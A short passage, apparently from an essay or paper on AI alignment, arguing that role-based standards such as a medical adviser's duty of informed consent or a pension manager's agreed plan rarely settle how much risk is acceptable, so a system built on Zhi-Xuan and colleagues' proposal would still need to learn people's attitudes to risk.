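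Standards of this kind would sometimes settle questions that preferences leave open. A medical adviser has to seek informed consent, which normally lets patients change their minds until treatment begins. The adviser should therefore follow the patient's choice after the test and should not book anything the patient cannot cancel. Savers, however, may reasonably want a pension manager to stick to an agreed plan when prices fall, even if they would be tempted to sell. The same attitude to risk could therefore lead the medical adviser to replan and the pension manager to keep to the original plan.

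But a role rarely determines how much risk is acceptable. Informed consent requires an adviser to explain the chances of success, but it doesn't settle whether to recommend nine years for certain or an 80% chance of 16. The plan a pension manager agrees with a saver usually starts with questions about how large a loss the saver could bear. Even a system built on Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' proposal would need to learn people's attitudes to risk. It would treat what it learned as evidence about how to do its job well, and would need a reason from outside the data to set that evidence aside.
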